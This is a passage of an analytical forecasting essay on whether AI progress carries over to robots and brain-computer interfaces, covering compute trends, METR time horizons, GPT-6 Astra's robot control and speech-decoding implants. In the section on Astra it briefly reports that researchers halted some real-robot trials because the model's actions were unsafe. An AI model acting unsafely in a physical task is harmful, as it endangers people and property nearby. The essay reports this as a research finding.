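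If a forecaster is unsure whether a slowdown will happen, the milestones become strongly dependent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pace of AI progress halves, and two AI milestones are due at the start and middle of 2030 on the old trend. With the slowdown, they arrive at the start of 2032 and the start of 2033. Each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, and the chance that both do is also 50%, because the slowdown decides both outcomes. Multiplying the two probabilities, as if the milestones were independent, would give 25%.

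The same reasoning applies to a robot milestone to the extent that the milestone depends on the same growth in compute, but it may not apply to one that depends on factories or clinical trials. The model covers only AI, and its data come from software tasks.

### Does the record up to 2026 fit the model?

Compute at the leading AI companies is still growing fast, in line with the model's near-term forecast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of data and analysis, compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The highest computing capacity of any single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

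The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Leading companies can increase their compute faster than the total supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If companies with a quarter of the total increased their compute 3.5-fold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would have almost all of it after four years. Unless chip production grows faster, their growth will have to slow around the end of the decade, even if investors remain enthusiastic. A slowdown like the one in the model is therefore plausible, though data from 2026 cannot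 confirm one that starts in 2028.

Time horizons are harder to reconcile with the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. If time horizon grew strictly in proportion to compute, the growth rate of compute would also have more than doubled. Neither chip sales nor training compute shows such a jump. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020.

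Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how METR measures tasks. METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and only 5 of its 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates rise from about 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so AI models crossed this easy stretch during the period of apparent acceleration. Fithian's result also casts doubt on the assumption that a given percentage increase in effective compute always has the same effect on time horizon.

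But time horizons kept rising quickly after the easy stretch. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Errors in the human completion times probably don't explain the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that such errors could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

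Another objection is that the benchmark is a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, perhaps partly because staff gave harder tasks to better models. Even so, AI could reach a one-month time horizon on METR's tasks years before it reaches one in a company's daily work, so a joint forecast should specify which milestone it uses.

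The evidence supports the view that compute strongly drives AI progress, but not that the two keep a fixed ratio. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard their test as decisive, because it used only two families of models and the levelling-off might be real. When they allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the R² rose to 0.972 and the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

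The model's most important restriction is that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms at an increasing rate without a matching increase in compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers as an input. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that the research staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had. If AI systems do the research, research labour could grow much faster.

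### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best evidence on this comes from one company, Anthropic, where investigators spent more than eleven weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

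That is a problem for a model in which only compute matters. But the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falling to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and that one prominent researcher had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

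Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of progress requires much more than double the research labour. Effective compute depends on algorithms and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms requires labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute also grows no faster, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

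METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that measured a narrower effect more directly. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning AI models. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two AI models on one task, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

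AI-driven research still needs compute, both to run AI agents and, in Cotra's account, to test ideas. But each chip can now support more agent work. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If AI labour keeps growing quickly, a compute slowdown would probably still delay many AI milestones together, but by less than Whitfill and colleagues project.

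### From AI research to laboratories, factories and clinics

None of these measurements shows that AI speeds up work on robots or BCIs. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. AI research is also unusually easy for AI to help with, because researchers can run many experiments as computer programs and check the results automatically.

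Even within AI research, progress is weaker where success is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest time-horizon update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one of these tasks AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

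Physical work adds delays that faster thinking may not remove. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about programming. If the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. Suppose an implant needs three years of design followed by five years of clinical trials. If AI speeds up the design tenfold, the project takes 5.3 years instead of eight, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. To speed it up much more, AI would have to shorten the trials, perhaps by helping to choose better designs or recruit patients.

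Evidence that scientists in other fields use AI doesn't show how much it helps them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The 17% could include preprints for which a model was used only to edit the text. Our forecaster therefore has good reason to expect AI to speed up further AI research, but she needs separate evidence before she raises the probability of robots or implants by the same amount.

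### AI's success could also hold the others back

As AI research speeds up, AI companies can gain more from each extra chip and may be willing to pay more for it. Robotics companies that need the same chips could then face higher prices or longer waits. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Investors might also prefer AI companies to BCI companies whose products are years from approval. These are reasons to expect competition, but they don't show how much it would affect robotics or BCIs.

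While chips are scarce, early success in AI could slightly lower the chance of reaching robotics or BCI milestones by 2030, even if help from AI raises the chance of reaching them by 2040.

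## Does progress in AI carry over to robots?

To clear a table, a robot has to recognise the plates, work out where they go, and move its arms and fingers so that nothing falls. General-purpose AI has helped with recognition and planning for years. Movement has been harder, and until 2026 better general-purpose models did little to improve it.

### How robot models are built

In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model broke a request into steps. To clean up a spill, for example, the robot would first get a rag. But the language model could not move the robot, so other software carried out each step, as Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The following year, Google researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2,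 took in an instruction and a camera image and produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Researchers call this kind of system a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second, too slow for many tasks.

In many later robot models, a vision-language model, which processes images and text, interprets the scene and the command, and robot-specific components plan and produce the movements. The vision-language model is often small and freely available. It has 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in π0, from Physical Intelligence, and 7 billion in Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure. A humanoid also needs motion-control software that adjusts its joints hundreds or thousands of times a second to keep it upright.

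These figures come from the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay by ameliakmichael. The essay argues that progress in robotics depends only weakly on progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Once a vision-language model can reliably identify the objects on a table, a better model doesn't necessarily help the robot pick them up.

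Frontier models are more useful for the reasoning parts of a task. Rivière and Denain expect robots to use them increasingly to work out what needs doing, where objects belong and how much of the task is done. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose. Other companies rely less on language models. Generalist AI, for example, trains its models on recordings of physical work.

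### Robot models use far less compute

If compute limited progress in both robotics and AI, it would be a strong shared driver of the two. Epoch AI tested this by comparing the training compute of frontier models with that of manipulation models, which control robot arms and hands. It found 26 manipulation models that developers had tried on real robots and with training compute it could estimate, then fitted a trend to the 14 that ranked among the five largest at the time. In August 2025, the largest manipulation models typically used about 1% as much compute as frontier models in other domains.

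| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (robots) | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ | 0.11% |
| Helix (robots) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| π0.5 (robots) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| GR00T-N1.5 (robots) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.12% |
| GPT-4 (general) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| Grok 4 (general) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

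Even these figures overstate the compute used for robotics, because Epoch AI included the compute used for any language or vision model inside the robot models. Among the ten models for which it separated the two, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 used the most robot-specific compute, at about 10²³ operations, which is one five-thousandth of Grok 4's total.

The 1% figure is rough. Based on the 90% confidence interval for the robot trend, the gap could be from about 20-fold to 400-fold. Epoch AI also left out some important models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute. It has not published a newer comparison.

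Many of the best robot models come from laboratories that also train much larger frontier models. These laboratories had enough compute to train larger robot models, so Epoch AI concludes that they probably couldn't have used more compute effectively, likely because data is scarce and hardware is limited.

On Epoch AI's trends, the largest robot models of August 2025 used about as much compute as frontier AI models did in September 2022. If growth in frontier compute slowed, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, robot developers could still increase their own compute a hundredfold. A slowdown could therefore delay AI milestones without delaying robots much, which weakens the case for compute as a shared driver of the two. But if something removed the other limits on robots, developers could use the spare compute to advance quickly, a possibility Epoch AI calls a "compute overhang".

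From 2018 to 2025, compute grew about 4.5-fold a year for the largest robotic manipulation models and about 5-fold a year for frontier AI models. These similar rates do not show that compute was limiting progress in both, especially since much of the robot models' compute came from the general models they were built on.

### What more data has achieved

By 2024, researchers had good evidence that robot models improve with scale, but only slowly. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and found that error rates usually fell as a power law. In the median study of data scaling, error was roughly proportional to D^(−0.217), where D is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error took about 24 times as much data. The same improvement took about 56 times as many parameters or 736 times as much compute, though the compute figure comes from a single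 paper.

Averaged across studies, the best success rate was only 67%. If errors kept falling at the median rate, going from 67% to 99% would take about ten million times as much data. Sartor and Thompson's average exponents imply that halving the error takes about 6 times as much data on tasks the robot has seen and nearly 90 times as much on tasks it has not. These averages may be too favourable, since they leave out studies in which more data did not help.

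Robotics companies have since shown that a model first trained on a very large general dataset can reach 99% on some tasks with far less new data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The largest public dataset has about a million episodes, which would have to average 16 minutes each to match that. The company found that errors in predicting the robot's next action fell predictably as training data grew.

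Generalist AI trained the successor, GEN-1, on half a million hours of data. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous system, and worked up to three times as fast. It needed about an hour of robot data to adapt to each new task.

By August 2026, Generalist AI had a model that could attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The rate rose to 83% after ten small updates to the model, using five minutes of data per task. The tasks were short and simple. The model had not been explicitly trained to learn from single examples, and the ability appeared after more than eight months of training on physical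 data.

Generalist AI's own results suggest that data still limits what its robotics models can do, although the company declared in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". It has found a way to collect much more data, but its models keep improving as they get more.

For a joint forecast, the source of these gains matters as much as their size. GEN-1 was trained from scratch on physical data rather than built on a frontier language model. If this approach is enough to produce capable robots, they could arrive without human-level AI, and their arrival would be weak evidence that human-level AI had also arrived.

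### Why the link might stay weak

A language model can learn from trillions of words and word fragments that people have already written. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) contrasts this with robot models, which need records of movement, touch and physical contact that somebody has to collect. A common method is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records the data. Simulation is cheaper but often fails to reproduce the complexity of real environments.

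Roboticists also work more slowly than AI researchers because they eventually have to test improvements on a real robot, as Inference Magazine points out in *And then we get the robots*. Even with perfect software, a robot would still be limited by its body. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand the article describes has 94 sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, but the advanced Shadow robot hand can lift only 4 kg. AI might suggest a better material for a robot's skin, but engineers would still have to test whether it survives a month of hard use.

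Reliability is another obstacle. The Robot Report notes that some jobs require success rates above GEN-1's 99%. A robot that makes 200 movements per shift, each with an independent 99% chance of success, would finish only about 13% of shifts without a mistake. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and found that most demonstrations showed robots fine-tuned for particular tasks and settings.

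A reader's comment on the Inference Magazine article raises a good objection to the hardware argument. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours, so a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do the same. If a person can make a robot tidy a house by remote control, the robot's body is good enough for that job, and only the control is missing. The argument is strongest for household work that teleoperators have already done. It doesn't apply to tasks that need better hands, and the robots would still have to be manufactured.

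### How AI could remove the data limit

Ameliakmichael's essay accepts that the link was weak when she wrote, but argues that it might become strong once frontier models pass a certain level of capability. She suggests that they could help in several ways without large new collections of robot data:

- They could build much more realistic simulations, for example by working out how friction affects a delicate object in a robot's hand.
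- They could extract training data from existing video. A video of someone folding a shirt does not specify the forces or joint movements a robot would need, but a capable model might infer them.
- They could invent better training methods, so that a robot learned more from the data it already had.
- They could control the robot themselves, or direct smaller models that do.

These approaches would bypass the slow collection of data, so robots could improve faster than past scaling trends imply. A robotics company might gain more from one new frontier model than from several years of its own recordings.

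The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Coding agents had been very useful in related fields but had not dramatically accelerated robotics. Training advanced robots might need physical data that no model can infer. Robot models might also succeed through existing methods before frontier models had much effect.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, seventeen days after the Foundation published the essay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that could control robot arms without robot-specific training. It came first among public entries on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark on which other frontier language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). Williams reports that Astra briefly ranked ahead of specialised robot models, including π0.5.

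This is the best evidence so far for a threshold. Language models improved for four years after SayCan but gained little ability to control robots directly, and then one model overtook the specialists. But the threshold may depend on something narrower than general intelligence. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) finds that whether a frontier language model can control a robot is "model-specific", and Williams links Astra's success to a jump in spatial reasoning. A forecaster could correctly predict when AI reaches human level and still be wrong about when it becomes good at moving objects.

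Progress since then has been fast. The company XDOF tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. Average success rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. Astra's improvement came with a new general-purpose model, whereas specialised robot companies had spent years collecting data to get gains like these.

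Other companies' models can now do some of this too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid, with five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. The models could walk the robot to a goal and usually play a tune on a toy piano. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, however, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

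Astra is also slow and expensive. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that a single decision took 18.56 seconds, and that putting pens in a holder took four hours and cost $55. By comparison, a BMW production line allows 37 seconds for loading a part. In the tests the article describes, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but inserted a round puzzle piece in only 2 of 20. Researchers also had to halt some trials on real robots because Astra's actions were unsafe.

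Frontier models may therefore be more useful alongside robot models than as replacements for them. In one test, having Astra review the actions proposed by a VLA model raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83%, without new data or retraining. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) also finds that combined systems did better overall in several studies of manipulation, though Astra's help sometimes caused failures on tasks that the robot model could complete alone. *VICTR* (2026) calls Astra a capable planner but finds that physical execution is still the bottleneck, and that robot-specific models are better at it.

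Some of Astra's success may depend on the setup. *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study in which Claude models' performance on robot tasks depended strongly on how researchers connected the model to the robot. A jump in test scores could therefore come partly from better connections, which would make it weaker evidence that the models themselves had crossed a threshold.

Astra also changes how to read Epoch AI's 1% figure. Epoch AI counts all the compute used to train a model if the model's parameters affect the robot's actions, so a robot controlled directly by a frontier model would have no compute gap. A compute slowdown that delayed the next frontier model would also delay robots of this kind, because they depend on the same training runs.

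In November 2026, OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group because its general-purpose models had proved directly useful for robots, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora instead. The company is also under pressure to cut costs, but says it remains committed to robotics.

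Astra's success may have made it harder for robotics companies to raise money. 虎嗅网 reports that their funding fell in September, and that investors had started to ask whether general-purpose models would replace their products. Investors had already become more cautious, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to Astra. If the effect is real, progress in AI could improve robots' software while hurting some of the companies that build robots.

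### A correlation that changes over time

If AI helps robots much more after it passes a threshold, the correlation between their milestones will depend on the deadline. For example, a forecaster might think that human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, and that it would have little time to help robots by 2030 but much more by 2040.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
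| Human-level AI | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Capable robots, if AI arrives | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Capable robots, if it does not | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Capable robots overall | 0.052 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.012 | 0.25 |
| Dependence ratio | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Event correlation | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Latent correlation (Gaussian copula) | 0.05 | 0.68 |

A single correlation coefficient would give a badly wrong answer for at least one date. Using the 2030 event correlation for 2040 would put the chance of both events at about 0.15 instead of 0.25. Using the 2040 correlation for 2030 would give about 0.05, four times the correct figure. A latent correlation would not solve the problem, because it also changes between the two dates.

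A forecaster can't easily detect this threshold from historical data. Before AI passes it, records of AI and robot progress might show almost no connection, even if a strong one appears later. Evidence from just after the threshold could overstate the connection, if Astra's rapid gains on easy tasks do not continue on hard ones. Even the studies that Sartor and Thompson reviewed contained hints of sudden change. In 18 of 275 comparisons of data size and 10 of 125 comparisons of model size, the smallest version failed completely while larger ones had some success, though other studies did not consistently reproduce these jumps.

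She would do better to forecast the threshold directly. She could estimate the chance that a general-purpose model will control ordinary robots reliably and at a useful speed by, say, 2032, then estimate the chance of capable robots by 2040 if that happens and if it doesn't. This also lets her set different thresholds for different milestones. Astra may already have passed the threshold for a simple demonstration, but a robot that does most household chores needs better speed and dexterity.

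Passing a threshold can also make a correlation disappear. Suppose that by 2035 everyone knows that AI can control robots well. The forecaster should then assign a higher probability to the robotics milestone, but she can no longer learn anything new from the AI milestone. She might still be uncertain about the price of motors or the strength of robot hands, and she might learn little about either from further news about AI.

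## Does progress in AI carry over to brain-computer interfaces?

A speech BCI has to record signals from the brain, decode what the user is trying to say, and keep doing both safely for years. AI has greatly improved decoding. Recording and long-term safety depend more on electrodes, surgery and clinical trials, which AI has changed much less.

### The stages of a BCI

| Stage | What happens | Could more compute or better AI speed it up? |
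|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Electrodes pick up electrical activity in or on the brain | Slightly. AI could suggest designs, but engineers must still find out how long they last in the body |
| Implantation | A surgeon or surgical robot puts the electrodes in place | Slightly. Better robots could help surgeons treat more people |
| Signal processing | Software removes noise and detects neurons firing | Hardly. It already takes about a millisecond |
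| Decoder | Software turns the signals into words or movements | Yes |
| Clinical use | Patients use the device, researchers monitor its safety, and regulators decide whether to allow sales | Partly. AI can shorten daily set-up, but not a year of follow-up |

### Speech decoding from 2023 to 2026

In most of the leading systems, the user tries to speak, and the decoder estimates several times a second which phoneme, or speech sound, the user is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words. Researchers measure accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence.

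*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reported the first successful decoding with a large vocabulary. The participant was a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and she could no longer speak intelligibly. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) described a man with ALS who had 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech movements. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed the same man for nearly two years. The 2024 error rates in this table come from a review of the field, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

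| Participant | Published | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with ALS | 2023 | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| Woman with ALS | 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Man with ALS | 2024 | 125,000 | about 30 | 9.8% at first, later 2.5% |
| Same man, speaking aloud | 2026 | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| Same man, mouthing silently | 2026 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

These error rates come from tests in which participants tried to say sentences shown on a screen. Ordinary conversation is harder. The man used his BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job, and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with 6 or 7 using his other ways of communicating. But the decoder got only 53% of his sentences completely right. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct. His sentences averaged 11 words, so at an error rate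 of 3.5% per word, about two thirds of them would have been perfect if errors were independent.

Another approach uses electrodes on the surface of the brain. The same review describes a 2025 system that decoded silent speech at 47.5 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Its output began about a second after the user began each attempt. Each test sentence had appeared about seven times in the training data, so the result is weaker evidence that the system could handle new sentences.

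In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease, had used its implant to speak freely, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. The company quoted two sentences that the decoder got exactly right, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than an error rate measured over a long test.

### How much of the improvement comes from AI?

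The man with ALS kept the same electrodes throughout, so the drop in word error rate from 9.8% to under 1% came mainly from better software and more training data. Card and colleagues replaced his original decoder, a recurrent neural network, with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

Public benchmarks separate the effects of better software from those of better hardware more cleanly, because everyone works with the same brain recordings. On recordings from the woman with ALS, the word error rate fell from 9.8% with the benchmark's original decoder to 6.2% with the system in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On recordings from the man, it fell from 6.7% to 1.6%.

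Some of these gains come from language models filling in what the neural signals leave unclear. In the 2023 study, Willett and colleagues reprocessed the same recordings with a better language model and cut the word error rate from 23.8% to 17.4%. Feng and colleagues varied the language model and the neural encoder, the part that interprets brain activity, separately. Their language model, a 5-gram model, judges each word by the four before it. These are the word error rates on validation recordings from the man:

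| Neural encoder | No external language model | 5-gram language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| Standard transformer | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| Feng and colleagues' encoder | 6.8% | 2.6% |

The language model at least halved the number of errors with every encoder. When both used the language model, the new encoder made about half as many errors as the recurrent network. Feng and colleagues report somewhat lower error rates for the two older encoders in another comparison, but the ranking is the same.

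The results in the column with no external language model still rely on some knowledge of language, because Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI trained on recordings of people talking, produces the text. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, trained a decoder directly on brain recordings from a person with ALS, and it got 23.8% of characters wrong without an external language model.

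A better language model can't recover information that the electrodes never recorded. It may even produce a fluent sentence that the user did not intend, which makes the error harder to notice. For example, the man with ALS rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct. The language model also has to match what the user is saying. When Feng and colleagues tried a mismatched 5-gram model with their encoder, the word error rate fell only from 6.8% to 6.2%.

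BCI researchers have made progress without the newest general-purpose models. For one benchmark, *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes a system in which ten decoders each proposed a sentence and a version of GPT-3.5, a model then about three years old, chose the best.

### Do decoders need more compute?

Card and colleagues trained their transformer on a single consumer graphics card in 24 to 36 hours. Such a card performs at most a few hundred trillion operations a second, so the run used less than 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is under a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even the robot models in the last section used thousands of times more compute than the speech decoder. A slowdown in the growth of compute would therefore have little direct effect on speech decoders.

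Larger models have not reliably helped either. Feng and colleagues tried different sizes of Whisper with the same neural encoder. The word error rate fell from 28% with 34 million parameters to 7% with 244 million, then rose to 13% with 769 million and 15% with 1.55 billion. They argue that large models overfit, learning the noise in a small set of brain recordings, but accept that larger models could become useful with more data. The comparison may also favour the 244-million version, because they built their system around it.

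Data is scarce because only people with implants can produce it. The two benchmarks contain 12,100 sentences from the woman and 10,948 from the man. *MAS-BIT* (2026), a newer decoder, combines recordings from both people but still trains on fewer than 17,000 sentences. The woman needed about 41 minutes to record 260 to 480 sentences.

More data helps, though the gains are uneven. *iBrain* (2026) increased pretraining data from 500 to 7,160 hours of brain recordings. On a test of predicting arm movements, this cut the share of variation that the model could not explain from 11.8% to 8.6%, with smaller gains after 2,000 hours. At that average rate, halving the unexplained share would take more than 300 times as much data. The recordings may repeat much of the same information, so data from more people and tasks could help more than extra hours. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework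 for Neural Decoding* (2025) found consistent gains in decoding monkeys' movements when the training data covered more sessions and animals.

For electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through the scalp, the trend looks more like ordinary AI scaling. *CSBrain* (2025) found that EEG decoding improved steadily as pretraining data grew from 10 to 9,000 hours, and that larger models also improved it. EEG needs no surgery, so researchers can collect data from many more people.

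Home use could make data less scarce for implants too. The man with ALS produced about 17 times as many sentences at home as his benchmark contains, and Card and colleagues did further training on those he confirmed as correct. They could collect so much only after a change in the trial's rules let his carers set up the equipment without a researcher present. His average use then rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. In this case, the rule change increased the supply of data more than extra computing power could have.

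### Electrodes and their lifetime

Stevenson and Kording estimated in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011) that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If training compute for leading language models keeps growing 5-fold a year, it will grow about 78,000-fold in the time it takes the number of recorded neurons to double.

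Willett and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of electrodes multiplied the word error rate by about 0.57. On that trend, cutting the error rate from 23.8% to 6% would take about two and a half doublings, or 17 years if electrode counts grew as slowly as the number of recorded neurons. Researchers got below 6% within a few years, although with a different participant. He had twice as many arrays in speech areas as the woman in the Willett study, which alone would predict an error rate of about 14%. Most of the later improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as better decoders, more data or better signals.

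The historical trend is a poor guide to any one product, because a company can add electrodes quickly by implanting more of an existing design. It is more useful for estimating how long fundamentally better sensors might take to develop. A milestone that requires recording from a million neurons would depend much more on new hardware than one that requires accurate speech decoding.

Implants also have to keep working. Decoders can adapt as signals change, but they can't recover signals from an electrode that has stopped recording. More than 90% of the electrodes on each of the man's four arrays could still detect neurons firing after 19 months. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes a woman who used a simpler implant at home for several years, eventually for 20 to 24 hours a day, mainly to call her caregiver.

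In October 2026, Paradromics announced four years of stable recording. Its first long-term human implant was only that June, so the four years of data cannot come from a participant in that trial. Showing that an implant lasts ten years in people takes ten years. AI might predict failures earlier, but regulators would need to trust the predictions.

### Trials and approval in late 2026

China cleared Neuracle's implant in March 2026, but the best-known American developers still can't sell theirs for general use. Neuralink, which is among the furthest ahead, announced in November 2026 that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, the large study a company normally uses to seek approval. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS may be eligible, but that the company didn't give the trial's size or length.

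Synchron's implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. According to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026), the company was preparing its own pivotal trial in June, helped by a $200 million funding round. Paradromics is at an earlier stage, with a feasibility study at three American medical centres. The FDA authorised the study in November 2025, and the first participant received her implant seven months later. She was speaking freely three months after that, so in her case preparing for the first operation took longer than getting the decoder to work.

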